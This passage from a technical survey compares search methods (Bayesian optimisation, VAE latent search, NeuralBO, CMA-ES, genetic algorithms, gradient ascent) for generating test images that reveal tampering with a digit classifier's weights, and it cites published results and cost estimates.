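Both functions choose t = 0.6, narrowly ahead of t = 0.4, because the score at 0.9 was slightly higher than the score at 0.1. The evaluation returns 1.00, which is the true peak. The procedure cannot confirm this, and it continues to t = 0.7, where the Gaussian process now predicts 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The actual score is 0.62, almost four standard deviations lower. The rise from 0.62 to 1.00 had pulled the prediction up, and the length scale of 0.2 was too long for a peak this narrow.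 Software usually re-estimates the length scale from the data during the search. Even then, the surrogate predicts well only to the extent that nearby points have similar scores, as the kernel assumes.

### Why 784 pixels are too many

That assumption is a problem for images. Frazier puts the practical limit of Bayesian optimisation at about 20 dimensions, and an MNIST image has 784. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, attribute the difficulty to the distance between points. The typical distance between two random points in a unit cube grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, and the squared-exponential kernel falls off exponentially with the square of that distance. They found that with a length scale of 0.5 in 24 dimensions, even 5,000 evaluations were practically independent. The table extends this calculation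 to images.

| Dimensions | Typical distance between random points | Correlation of their scores at ℓ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 0.0003 |
| 49 | 2.9 | 0.00000008 |
| 784 | 11.4 | below 10⁻¹¹³ |

With correlations this small, the surrogate's prediction for a new image is just the prior, so earlier evaluations do not help choose the next image.

To remedy this, Hvarfner and colleagues make the length scale grow with the square root of the dimension. For 784 pixels, this could mean a length scale of 14 instead of 0.5, which raises the typical correlation to 0.72. However, random points in so many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so nearly every pair then has a correlation between 0.70 and 0.74. The surrogate can therefore estimate the average score but can hardly distinguish one distant image from another.

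Still, the old limit of 20 dimensions no longer holds as a general rule. Hvarfner and colleagues obtained good results with ordinary Bayesian optimisation on problems with far more variables. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) attributes many earlier failures to an initial length scale that is too short, which makes the gradient used to fit it vanish, so it never changes. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) confirms this, but concludes that success at around 1,000 dimensions comes from local search and not from a well-fitted surrogate. One widely used technique takes the best point so far and changes about 20 of its coordinates at random. On a digit image, this would change about 20 of the 784 pixels, adding speckles to the current best image. That may well raise the score,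 but the reason for using a Gaussian process was to search globally.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how alike two digits are. Suppose an image of a 1 is a vertical bar two pixels wide and 20 pixels high, at full brightness on a black background. If we move the bar two pixels to the right, 80 pixels change, and the distance from the original image is √80, about 8.9. If we erase the bar, only 40 pixels change, and the distance is about 6.3. By this measure, a blank image is more like the original 1 than a slightly shifted 1 is. Phan-Trong and colleagues similarly object that standard kernels are too simple to capture the similarity between images.

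The time needed to fit the Gaussian process adds to the problem. Inverting K takes time proportional to the cube of the number of evaluations, so each refit takes a thousand times as long with 2,000 evaluations as with 200. The number of pixels doesn't directly affect the inversion time, but a larger space usually needs more evaluations. Phan-Trong and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a neural network for both reasons, though they also shrink the images.

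### Searching a 7 by 7 grid

They reduce the 28 by 28 image to a 7 by 7 grid, where each cell corresponds to a block of 4 by 4 pixels. They then search over the grid's 49 brightness values and enlarge the best grids to full size.

If enlargement copies each value across its block, the search can't produce any detail smaller than a block. A single white pixel on black becomes, at best, a block at one-sixteenth brightness. A fine checkerboard becomes plain grey, since both average 0.5 in every block. A stroke two pixels wide that passes through the middle of a block becomes a stroke four pixels wide at half brightness. A smoother method of enlargement would hide the edges of the blocks, but the search would still be limited to images that 49 numbers can describe.

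The restriction also limits which weight changes a test can reveal. In a fully connected first layer, a neuron has a separate weight for each pixel. When all 16 pixels in a block have the same brightness v, the block contributes v(w₁ + … + w₁₆) to the neuron's input. If tampering adds 0.1 to one of these weights and subtracts 0.1 from another, the sum doesn't change, and no image made of uniform blocks can reveal the change. Phan-Trong and colleagues tampered with networks by adding independent noise to every weight, and such noise would almost never cancel out exactly. The coarse grid could therefore be a greater handicap against an attacker who retrains the network to respond to fine detail than it is in their experiment.

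The search does not constrain the result to look like a digit. MNIST digits fit into a central area of 20 by 20 pixels, which is only about 5 by 5 cells, so even a genuine digit would come out as a group of blurred patches. Phan-Trong and colleagues also maximise the sensitivity score without He and colleagues' requirement that the image stay close to a natural one. The search can therefore explore a wider range of images, but a host that inspects its queries could easily pick out the results.

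Shrinking the image cuts the number of dimensions to one-sixteenth, and every remaining coordinate affects a visible part of the image. But it doesn't fully solve the distance problem either. With 49 dimensions, random grids are still nearly independent under a Gaussian process with a length scale of 0.5, so the length scale has to be longer or the search has to be local.

### Searching the latent space of an autoencoder

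BCD uses a compression that it learns from examples. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image x into a normal distribution over short lists of numbers called latent codes. The decoder turns a code z back into an image. Training minimises a loss with two parts, which one can write as

reconstruction error + β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)).

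The first part measures how much the decoded image differs from the original. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z|x) is from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. It keeps the codes close to the origin and discourages gaps between them, so most codes in that region decode to something like a digit. The weight β (unrelated to the β in the upper confidence bound) sets the balance between the two parts.

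Once the owner has trained the VAE on digits, the search itself has the form that Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025), in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, give for latent-space Bayesian optimisation in general:

1. Choose a box that allows each coordinate of the code to range from −δ to δ.
2. Spread a few starting codes over the box, decode each one into an image, and compute that image's score.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the pairs of codes and scores.
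4. Find the code in the box with the highest acquisition value, decode it, score the image, and add the pair to the data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out, then keep the image with the best score.

The Gaussian process uses only codes and scores, but in BCD each score comes from running the owner's original network on a full-size decoded image. Moss and colleagues warn that some decoders produce a different output each time from the same code, which adds noise to the scores used to fit the surrogate. With greyscale digits, the owner can avoid this by always using the decoder's average brightness values. Kuttichira and colleagues report that BCD can produce a sample that detects a compromised model without many queries.

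#### Where the blurry images come from

The decoded images look far more like digits than enlarged grids do, but the ones that make good tests are often blurred. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, explains the blur with a simplified VAE in which each class has a single typical image aⱼ. With squared error as the measure of reconstruction, the best possible decoder outputs

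f(z) = r₁(z)a₁ + r₂(z)a₂ + …,

where rⱼ(z) is the probability that code z came from class j. Deep inside the region of the 4s, the output is the typical 4. In the strip between the 4s and the 9s, which Kalinin calls a wall, the output is a mixture of the two. A pixel that is white in one and black in the other comes out grey.

This is partly convenient, because the sensitivity score is high where the classifier is uncertain between two digits, and a mixture of a 4 and a 9 is a natural place to look for such uncertainty. However, Kalinin notes that a classifier may also have low confidence because of blur or some other decoding error. The walls also come from the VAE, and the decision boundary of the owner's classifier may lie elsewhere.

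The walls are also narrow. In the simplest version, with two equally common classes and one latent coordinate, Kalinin's formulas imply that weakening the second part of the loss a hundredfold can narrow the wall only by about half, from roughly 0.08 to 0.04 units. Less regularisation therefore keeps the blends but confines them to a thinner strip of a box that might be six units wide. A Gaussian process with a length scale suited to the large flat regions can easily miss that strip, much as it overestimated the score at t = 0.7 in the example. Moss and colleagues report the same difficulty for molecules, where the function from codes to scores can be harder to learn than the function from the original structures to scores. Long, Cartis and Fink Shustin (2025) try to give the latent space a more useful structure by adding a metric loss to the VAE's training.

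#### How large to make the box

A small search box may exclude the best code, but a larger one takes more evaluations to explore. In two dimensions, a box from −3 to 3 in each dimension is a good compromise because it contains about 99% of the codes of real digits, if those codes follow the standard normal distribution. In 20 dimensions, the same range contains 95% of the codes, but they fill very little of the box. The squared distance of a code from the origin averages 20, whereas for a point drawn uniformly from the box it averages 60, with a standard deviation of about 12. Most of the starting points therefore lie well outside the region that the decoder was trained on. Shrinking the box to ±1.73 makes the two averages equal but excludes more than four-fifths of the codes.

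Moss and colleagues point out that this gets worse with dimension, because nearly all of a high-dimensional normal distribution lies in a thin shell around the origin, and no box matches that shape. In a 128-dimensional VAE for molecules, 95% of the training examples they checked had codes inside a shell only 0.06 thick. They instead fit the Gaussian process to the original objects and use the VAE only to propose candidates, so they don't need a box. For digits, this would require a kernel that compares images sensibly, which the VAE was supposed to make unnecessary.

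The owner therefore faces a trade-off in choosing the code's length. A code with two coordinates is easy to search, but the decoder has to leave out much of the variation in handwriting. Using 20 or more coordinates gives sharper images, but the box then poorly describes where the useful codes are.

#### Test images that no code produces

A decoder with a 20-number code can produce only a 20-dimensional set of images within the 784-dimensional space of possible images, so the search can find the maximum only within that set. If the image with the highest sensitivity score is a strange texture that resembles no digit, the search can't find it, however many evaluations it makes.

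This matters less to an owner who needs inconspicuous test images, because they would reject the strange texture anyway. An owner who cares only about detection can measure what the compression loses by starting from the best decoded image, following the score's gradient in pixel space for a few steps, and checking how much the score rises. A large rise would show that the compression excluded much better test images nearby.

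### Moving a real digit until its label changes

Wang and colleagues' method, PublicCheck, also uses a VAE's latent codes, but it starts each search from a real digit and needs no surrogate. For MNIST, they suggest a code of about 20 numbers. They train the VAE to make the coordinates independent, so that changing one should alter a single attribute of the digit. They measure reconstruction error with a perceptual similarity score (LPIPS) instead of comparing pixels, so Kalinin's result about averaged images doesn't apply exactly.

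The method encodes a reference digit as z and looks for the smallest shift Δz for which the decoded image of z + Δz gets a different label from the decoded image of z. Comparing two decoded images, instead of comparing with the original digit, prevents an error in reconstruction from passing for a change of label. To find the shift, PublicCheck minimises

max(0, log p_y − log p_c),

where p_y is the probability of the starting label and p_c is that of the most probable other label. This loss reaches zero when the two tie. The search uses an evolution strategy: it tries random shifts around its current estimate, computes the loss for each, and moves the estimate towards the shifts that did well. Because it usually has to find only one number, the size of the shift along a chosen attribute, it generally takes fewer than 100 iterations.

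PublicCheck then adds small random variations around the shift it has found, with a default standard deviation of 0.05. Some of the images keep the old label and others get the new one, but all should lie close to the boundary. A final filter compares each image with about ten reference digits of the class that the network assigns to it. The filter keeps an image only if its perceptual distance from each reference is no greater than the average distance between the references. In Wang and colleagues' tests on digit classifiers, five of these images were enough to expose every backdoored or pruned model.

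The main difference from BCD is that this search starts from a real digit. Starting there and making the smallest change that alters the label tends to keep the search in the region where the decoder is reliable, so it doesn't need a guessed box for the whole latent space. It can also produce many distinct test images by starting from different digits. However, it does not look for the most sensitive image. It stops at the nearest point of the decision boundary, even if the network's outputs are not very sensitive to the weights there, and the random variations then move many images slightly off the boundary. This probably helps explain why PublicCheck's images flipped less often than IBSF's and SDBF's in Hoque and colleagues' comparison. If no shift below the permitted maximum changes the label, that reference digit yields no test image.

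### Results at the edge of the box

The best point that a Bayesian search finds sometimes lies on the edge of the permitted range. Hvarfner and colleagues attribute this to a very long fitted length scale in some direction, which happens when that coordinate seems not to affect the score. Many researchers have instead regarded it as an inherent fault of the method in high dimensions, because the edges are far from the existing data and so have high uncertainty. But Hvarfner and colleagues prove that when the evaluations are nearly independent and the best score is above the prior mean, expected improvement prefers points close to the best one so far.

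In a VAE, this can happen with a coordinate that the decoder has learned to ignore, where an extreme value is harmless because it doesn't change the image. But if the score is still rising at the edge along a coordinate that does change the image, a better code may lie outside the box. The owner can enlarge the box and continue, but should look at the decoded images, because far from the training data the decoder may produce shapes that no longer resemble digits.

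In the 7 by 7 grid, a cell at the edge of its range is completely black or white. Results with such cells are expected, because the sensitivity score grows with the length of the feature vector and more contrast often lengthens it. The search can't go beyond the permitted brightness values, so a point on the edge may be the true optimum.

*Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (2021) proposes a way to keep latent searches away from codes that decode badly. The method estimates how uncertain the decoder is about each code, then either excludes codes above a threshold or builds the uncertainty into the surrogate. For tamper detection, the threshold needs care because images between two digits are also unusual, and a strict limit might remove some of the best test inputs along with the failed decodings.

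## Replacing the Gaussian process with a neural network

Phan-Trong and colleagues keep the Bayesian optimisation loop but use a neural network as the surrogate, hoping it will learn which images are alike instead of relying on pixel distance. Their algorithm, NeuralBO, takes the approach that *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020) uses to pick repeatedly from a finite list of options and extends it to continuous spaces such as the 7 by 7 grid. The surrogate is a separate network from the owner's digit classifier, whose scores it learns to predict.

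### One round of NeuralBO

The surrogate takes a grid x of 49 brightness values and returns a predicted score

ŝ(x; θ) = √500 × W₂φ(W₁x),

where φ replaces negative values with zero, W₁ has 500 rows, W₂ has one row, and θ stands for all 25,000 weights together. The weights start at random values θ₀. For any grid, the search can compute the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights at θ₀. Write v(x) for this list of derivatives divided by √500. It always refers to the starting weights, so training doesn't change it.

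The search also keeps a table U with one row and one column per weight, which starts as λ times the identity matrix. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the variance of the prediction for any grid as σ²(x) = λ v(x)ᵀU⁻¹v(x).
2. Draw a random function whose value at x has a normal distribution with mean ŝ(x; θ) and variance ν²σ²(x).
3. Find the grid that maximises this random function and compute its true score y.
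4. Retrain the surrogate from θ₀ on all the grids scored so far, minimising ½ Σ(ŝ(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)² + ½ × 500λ‖θ − θ₀‖².
5. Replace U with U + v(x)v(x)ᵀ for the new grid, which lowers the variance there and at similar grids.

Steps 2 and 3 are known as Thompson sampling. The algorithm specifies the random function only point by point, but drawing its values independently at neighbouring grids would produce noise that nobody could maximise. Drawing a single list of weight changes δ from a normal distribution with covariance ν²λU⁻¹ and using ŝ(x; θ) + v(x)·δ gives a smooth function with the required variance everywhere.

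The constant ν controls how much the search explores. Suppose two grids A and B both start with variance 1, v(A)·v(B) is 0.5, and λ is 0.01. After the search has scored A, the variance falls to 0.01 at A but only to 0.75 at B. If the retrained surrogate predicts 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, the random function is higher at B than at A practically never with ν = 0.1, 28% of the time with ν = 1, and 48% with ν = 10. Phan-Trong and colleagues chose among these three values by grid search, so an owner who does the same would need three runs. Their other settings were λ = 0.01 and 50 epochs (passes through the data) per retraining, in batches of 50 with a learning rate of 0.001.

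### How much of the Gaussian process remains

The new surrogate replaces only the Gaussian process's mean. A standard matrix identity turns the variance in step 1 into

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k, with k(x, x′) = v(x)·v(x′),

which is the variance of a Gaussian process with noisy observations. Its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, compares two images by how similarly they would pull on the surrogate's starting weights. Those weights are random and the kernel stays fixed, so the uncertainty never benefits from what the surrogate learns about digits.

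The published formula for the surrogate contains no added constants, so doubling every brightness value doubles the prediction, whatever the weights. As a faint digit is brightened, the surrogate's prediction can therefore only follow a straight line, while the sensitivity score can rise and then fall if the digit crosses a decision boundary. The surrogate's highest positive prediction also always lies on the edge of the permitted range, with at least one cell at an extreme value. Adding a fiftieth input that always equals 1 would remove these restrictions.

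Retraining the network takes longer than inverting the Gaussian process's covariance matrix when there are few evaluations, but retraining time grows in proportion to the number of evaluations, while inversion time grows with its cube. By a rough count, retraining needs fewer arithmetic operations than a single inversion only after about 4,700 evaluations. If the Gaussian process needs 50 inversions to re-estimate its length scale, that threshold falls to about 700.

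Memory use follows a similar pattern. At 49 dimensions, U has 625 million entries, or 2.5 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and K reaches that size only after 25,000 evaluations. Phan-Trong and colleagues found that NeuralBO's memory use stayed almost constant over 6,000 evaluations while that of a Gaussian process grew quickly, but their task had 14 dimensions, so U had less than a tenth as many entries as it would for the digit grid.

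### The regret bound at 49 dimensions

Phan-Trong and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the search. It concerns the cumulative regret R_T, which adds up, over T evaluations, how far each score fell short of the best possible score. If R_T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall tends to zero, and the best image found must be at least as good as the average one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem says that with high probability R_T is at most of order

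√(T γ_T).

Here γ_T is the maximum information gain, the most that any T evaluations could reveal about the function. For the neural tangent kernel in d dimensions, γ_T is of order T^(1−1/d), so the regret is of order T^(1−1/(2d)) and the average shortfall is of order T^(−1/(2d)). The table shows how slowly the average shortfall decreases as T grows.

| Dimensions | Order of the average shortfall | Share left after 2,000 evaluations | Factor by which T must grow to halve it |
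|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(−1/4) | 15% | 16 |
| 10 | T^(−1/20) | 68% | 1 million |
| 20 | T^(−1/40) | 83% | 1 trillion |
| 49 | T^(−1/98) | 93% | 3 × 10²⁹ |

For the digit grid, a regret bound of order T^0.99 guarantees almost no progress. The full bound is even weaker because it includes a factor that grows with the square root of d log T. At 49 dimensions, this factor outweighs the improvement in the table until T reaches roughly 10²¹, so at any practical T the leading term of the guaranteed average shortfall grows as the search continues.

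The theorem still improves on earlier ones. The regret bound in *Neural Thompson Sampling* is of order γ_T√T, up to logarithmic factors, and grows faster than T in more than two dimensions. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) shows that the corresponding bound for NeuralUCB, a closely related method, can grow in proportion to T. The methods themselves may do much better than these bounds.

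The improvement depends on the assumption that the noise in the scores is independent of the images chosen. A search that picks each image using earlier noisy scores violates this assumption. The owner of the digit classifier can ignore this problem because the sensitivity score is calculated exactly.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The surrogate's width must exceed a constant times T⁶L⁶ log(TL/α), where L is the number of layers and α the permitted probability of failure. For 2,000 evaluations, two layers and α = 0.05, this is about 5 × 10²² times the constant, whereas Phan-Trong and colleagues used a width of 500. The required width also grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which approaches zero when two evaluated images are nearly the same. A search that closes in on a peak produces such images, although *Provably and Practically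 Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes a positive lower limit on this eigenvalue as a mild and common assumption.

Finally, the theorem covers only functions that the tangent kernel can represent. If the network has no bias terms, these functions all double when the image's brightness doubles. The sensitivity score doesn't scale this way, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Earlier analyses avoided this problem by requiring all inputs to have length 1. Evidence for using NeuralBO on digits therefore has to come from experiments.

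### Results on synthetic functions

Phan-Trong and colleagues tested NeuralBO on three standard functions with many local optima (Ackley, Levy and Michalewicz), each in 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions. They ran each method ten times, with 2,000 noisy evaluations per run. They compared NeuralBO with three searches that use Gaussian processes, one that uses a random forest, and two that use neural networks in other ways. NeuralBO was significantly better in 65 of the 72 comparisons.

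Four of the seven exceptions involved NeuralGreedy, which adds random noise to the scores before training a network and then maximises the network's prediction. It uses no variance formula or table U. NeuralBO showed no significant advantage over it on Levy in 20, 50 or 100 dimensions, or on Michalewicz in 100. An owner could therefore try NeuralGreedy before computing U. The other three exceptions were comparisons with Gaussian-process searches on Michalewicz, two of them in 50 dimensions.

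NeuralBO also performed best on 24 functions from COCO, a public benchmark platform, in 2 to 10 dimensions with a budget of 20 evaluations per dimension. But all the competitors were surrogate methods. Neither experiment included an evolution strategy, although evolution strategies are among the strongest methods on the same 24 functions when the budget is larger. The Gaussian processes also used the squared-exponential kernel, which later work showed needs a longer length scale in high dimensions.

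### CMA-ES

The best known of these is the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy (CMA-ES), which has no surrogate. Hansen (2016) explains in *The CMA Evolution Strategy* that it keeps a normal distribution over the search space, with a centre, an overall step size and a covariance matrix C that describes the distribution's shape. In each generation, it draws a few candidates from this distribution, then scores and ranks them. The new centre is a weighted average of the better half. CMA-ES also updates C to stretch the distribution in the directions that led to good candidates. The step size grows if successive moves of the centre point the same way and shrinks if they cancel out.

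CMA-ES suits this problem because it uses only the ranking of the scores. In the two-class example, the sensitivity score fell several hundredfold between the decision boundary and 99% confidence. A surrogate has to fit values that differ this much, and the result depends on whether the owner gives it the score or its logarithm. CMA-ES behaves identically with either. However, it gets little information wherever many candidates tie, which can happen when the score counts changed labels among a few modified copies.

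The default number of candidates per generation is 4 + ⌊3 ln d⌋, or 15 for the digit grid. A small population helps the search converge quickly, while a larger one helps it avoid local optima. *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) describes restart strategies that start with a small population and double it at each restart to get both benefits. One variant records the peaks that earlier runs visited and repels new candidates from them. An owner who wants several different test images could use this variant to collect one from each peak.

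High dimension limits CMA-ES because it has to learn a covariance matrix, which has 1,225 separate entries for 49 variables and 307,720 for 784. At the default learning rates, replacing most of an old matrix takes between 5,000 and 6,000 evaluations on the grid and more than a million on full-size images. De Nobel and colleagues note that this can make learning the full matrix impractical even when the computer could handle the algebra. The separable variant learns only one variance per variable, so it adapts much faster but ignores that neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same stroke.

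### Genetic algorithms and random forests

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of images, recombines the better ones and alters the results at random. *DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) used one to find images on which a network and its quantised copy disagree. The search makes 1,000 noisy versions of a test image and treats each pixel as a gene. It favours images with a small gap between the two highest scores before softmax, which moves the population towards a decision boundary.

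On LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, the search succeeded from all 100 starting images when the copy stored half or all of its weights with 16 bits instead of 32. When only 1% of the weights had changed, it succeeded from 95. DeepXplore, an earlier method that follows gradients, succeeded from at most 6. The search runs each new image through both models and stops when they first disagree, so these figures are not flip rates. An owner can compute the gap from the original model alone, but then cannot tell when to stop.

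*DiffChaser* also shows that false alarms near a boundary are a real risk. When the researchers converted the two digit-recognition networks to Apple's CoreML format without quantising them, the search still found disagreements from 85 to 89 of 100 starting images. They suspect that differences in numerical precision caused these disagreements.

*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the gap between the top scores doesn't measure any difference between the two models. Its method, DFLARE, changes one image at a time and rewards changes that increase the difference between the two models' probabilities or produce new combinations of outputs. It also learns which kinds of change tend to help. Across 21 pairs of original and compressed models, DFLARE needed an average of 25 queries and half a second to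 find each disagreement, compared with more than 3,600 queries and 52 seconds for DiffChaser.

The gain requires access to both models' probabilities. An owner who sees only labels from the host could still run DFLARE against modified copies they make themselves. *DiffGAN* (2024) again uses a genetic algorithm to find disagreements between models, but it searches the inputs of an image generator instead of pixels to keep the images valid and varied.

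A random forest can also serve as the surrogate. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which divides the search space into regions and predicts the average score in each. It handles discrete choices well, such as which digit to start from. But it can never predict a score higher than the highest already observed, and Phan-Trong and colleagues note that forests extrapolate poorly. NeuralBO beat the forest in all 12 of their synthetic settings.

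### Recent work on surrogate-assisted search

Some researchers add a surrogate to CMA-ES to save evaluations. In *Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization*, Zim and Holeňa (2026) trained five small networks on the ranks of past scores and used them in place of the true function in some generations. The more accurately the networks had ranked the latest candidates, the more generations they were used for, up to four in a row.

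On the 24 COCO functions, with 250 evaluations per dimension, this method was never significantly better than any of four existing versions of CMA-ES. On one five-dimensional function with many peaks, plain CMA-ES succeeded in all 15 runs and the new method in none. A simple linear-quadratic surrogate did far better on functions whose variables act separately. These results count against treating a neural surrogate as a safe default, but they don't contradict the NeuralBO experiments, which had different competitors and budgets. Zim and Holeňa conclude that the right surrogate depends on the function's shape, which the owner of a new classifier doesn't know in advance.

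*Optimization by Directional Attacks* (Bouchet and Vidal, 2025) instead considers maximising a known function of a trained network's outputs. The method alternates between attack steps, which change the input to push the network's outputs in a chosen direction, typically by following gradients, and a derivative-free local search that converges reliably but slowly. In experiments on three problems, the attack steps were unreliable alone, but the combination was as reliable as derivative-free search and faster. The entropy objective of IBSF fits this format, but the sensitivity score does not, because it also depends on derivatives with respect to the weights. The method could still help with step 3 of NeuralBO, where the search has to maximise a function built from the surrogate.

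### Choosing by dimension and evaluation cost

A surrogate saves time only if scoring an image takes longer than choosing which image to score. Phan-Trong and colleagues call the sensitivity score expensive, but for Le Merrer and Trédan's digit network, one score takes roughly 30 million arithmetic operations, which run in milliseconds. Retraining the surrogate after 2,000 evaluations takes about 15 billion operations, so CMA-ES could score about 500 more images in the time NeuralBO takes to choose one.

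The table turns this into a rule of thumb. The boundaries are approximate, since no study has compared all these methods on sensitive samples.

| Search space | Score takes milliseconds | Score takes seconds or more |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 20 variables, such as a latent code | CMA-ES with restarts | Gaussian process |
| About 20 to 100 variables, such as the 7 by 7 grid | CMA-ES with restarts | Gaussian process with a long length scale, or a neural surrogate |
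| Several hundred variables, such as all 784 pixels | Separable CMA-ES, or a genetic algorithm from a real digit | Compress the images first |
| Mostly discrete choices | Genetic algorithm | Random forest |

The right-hand column applies when the original network is very large, when each score requires running dozens of modified copies, or when a broker has to pay for every query to a sealed model.

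## Choosing between random inputs, gradients and black-box search

The searches in the table above all work without derivatives. But the owner of the digit classifier has the original's weights, so they can easily compute derivatives, or they could skip the search and send ordinary images. Black-box search is worth using only if it finds better test inputs than these alternatives, or equally good ones with less effort.

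### How many queries a search saves

Ordinary images need no preparation, so the owner only has to query the model with them. If each image has probability p of changing label on the tampered model, n independently chosen images will all miss the tampering with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many inputs He and colleagues needed to reduce this miss rate to 0.1%. "Selected" samples come from the same pool as the random ones, but the owner picks them so that together they activate as many neurons as possible.

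| Change | Ordinary images | Sensitive samples picked at random | Selected sensitive samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign network retrained to misread stop signs | 125 | 6 | 2 |
| Same network retrained to read stop signs as "speed limit 100" | 116 | 4 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 network compressed to a quarter of its size | 189 | 29 | 18 |

The column for ordinary images implies flip rates of 5.4%, 5.8% and 3.6%. At rates like these, an owner might send 200 queries using ordinary images instead of searching for test inputs.

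A search saves much more when ordinary images almost never change label. The flip rates that Hoque and colleagues measured show how much this varies. For a 95% chance of at least one changed label, an owner who suspects quantisation needs about 13 ordinary images or 3 SDBF samples. For last-layer fine-tuning, the numbers are about 1,250 and 13. (This assumes that every altered model in a family has the same flip rate. If some are harder to expose, the owner needs more inputs of either kind.)

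Simple changes that take little computation can also make ordinary images better at detecting tampering. He and colleagues added random noise to face images, rotated them or distorted them, and sent the results to a tampered face-recognition network. All three kinds detected the tampering more often than the unaltered images did, but they detected it less often than sensitive samples and looked less like the originals. The changes probably help because a network's predictions are less confident for images unlike its training data, so more of those images lie near a decision boundary.

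Another option that needs little computation is to choose among existing images. The owner can run all 10,000 MNIST test images through the original network and keep those with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities. For the digit network with 669,706 weights, this takes about 13 billion arithmetic operations, or roughly a second on a laptop. Any more elaborate search should have to beat this baseline.

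### Gradient ascent from a natural image

The algorithm in *VerIDeep* maximises the sensitivity score S(x) by projected gradient ascent. The owner chooses which weights to include in the score, a step size, a maximum number of steps and a limit ε on how far the image may move. The search then runs as follows:

1. Take a natural image v₀ and set v = v₀.
2. For each output, compute how its squared derivatives ‖gᵢ‖² change with every pixel of v, and add up the results over all outputs. This gives the direction in which S rises fastest.
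3. Move v a small step in that direction.
4. Set any pixel that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until v is farther than ε from v₀ or the steps run out.
6. Store v together with the original model's output for it.

He and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.001. They measured distance as ‖v − v₀‖/‖v₀‖, which lets a bright image change more than a dark one. Each sample took an average of 3.2 seconds on one graphics card.

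The search stops once the image passes the closeness limit ε, and the algorithm doesn't pull it back. The result can therefore overshoot ε by one step, and the search never explores other images at the same distance from v₀. An owner could instead shrink v − v₀ to length ε whenever it gets too long and continue the search. This may find a higher score without making the image look any less natural.

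#### Why the starting image matters

Gradient ascent tends to climb the peak nearest to where it starts, and it may start where the score is almost flat. In the earlier example of blending a 4 with a 9, the score rises about 3,000 times more steeply at t = 0.5 than at t = 0, the pure 4. If each step is proportional to the gradient, a step size that works well at t = 0.5 barely moves the search at t = 0.

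He et al. used Adam, an optimiser that largely removes this problem by dividing each pixel's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Maximising the logarithm of the score also helps, because the logarithm's slope is about 20 at t = 0 and 9 at t = 0.5.

Inactive neurons are harder to deal with. If a neuron outputs zero for the current image and small pixel changes leave it at zero, the gradient does not show that activating it would raise the score. The starting image therefore influences which weights the final sample can test.

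Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021) object in *Sensitive Samples Revisited* that the method depends on a suitable starting point and a convex search space. A space is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The permitted pixel values form a convex space, which is why clipping each pixel separately is enough in step 4. But the search can still miss the best image, because the score has many peaks.

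### Results on traffic signs

He and colleagues tested the algorithm on a seven-layer network that recognises more than 40 kinds of German traffic sign. In the attack that made it misread stop signs, they generated a pool of 100 sensitive samples, drew a few and compared top-1 labels. They repeated this 10,000 times. With two inputs, the detection rates were:

- 100% for selected sensitive samples (99.97% in their more precise table)
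- 92.9% for sensitive samples picked at random
- 10.6% for natural images.

If the two inputs succeed or fail independently, these rates imply that a single random sensitive sample changes label about 73% of the time and a natural image about 5.5% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the gradient search.

Selection improves the results further because the samples complement each other. A single selected sample detected the attack 87.7% of the time. Two selected samples both missed it in only 0.03% of cases, compared with the 1.5% expected if they failed independently.

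The repetitions drew new inputs but apparently kept the same tampered network, so these percentages show only how reliably the samples expose that one network. To measure the smallest miss rates in the conference paper, He and colleagues repeated the draw 100 million times with pools of 500 samples. They must have reused samples, because generating a new pool each time would have taken about 5,000 years at 3.2 seconds per sample. Across Hoque and colleagues' 270 altered models, sensitive samples outperformed natural images by a much smaller margin, though with a different variant of the score.

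### What a gradient costs

An owner without access to derivatives can estimate a gradient by finite differences, which involves scoring the image, changing one variable slightly, scoring it again and dividing the change in score by the change in the variable. A full gradient takes one evaluation per variable, plus one for the unchanged image. The table shows how many gradients an owner could estimate this way with 2,000 evaluations, the number Phan-Trong and colleagues used on their synthetic functions.

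| Search space | Variables | Evaluations per gradient | Gradients from 2,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 784 | 785 | 2 |
| 7 by 7 grid | 49 | 50 | 40 |
| Latent code | 20 | 21 | 95 |

Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients during training, gives the exact gradient with a small multiple of the computation needed for one evaluation, however many variables there are. If the multiple is four, the same budget allows 500 gradients in any of these spaces.

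Backpropagation also works on a compressed image. Enlarging a grid and decoding a VAE's code are both differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the grid's 49 brightness values or the code's 20 numbers. An owner who searches a latent space, for example to keep the images looking like digits, can therefore still use gradients.

If the score covers only the last layer, it is cheaper still. The calculation for two classes extends to any number, and leaving out the constants it gives

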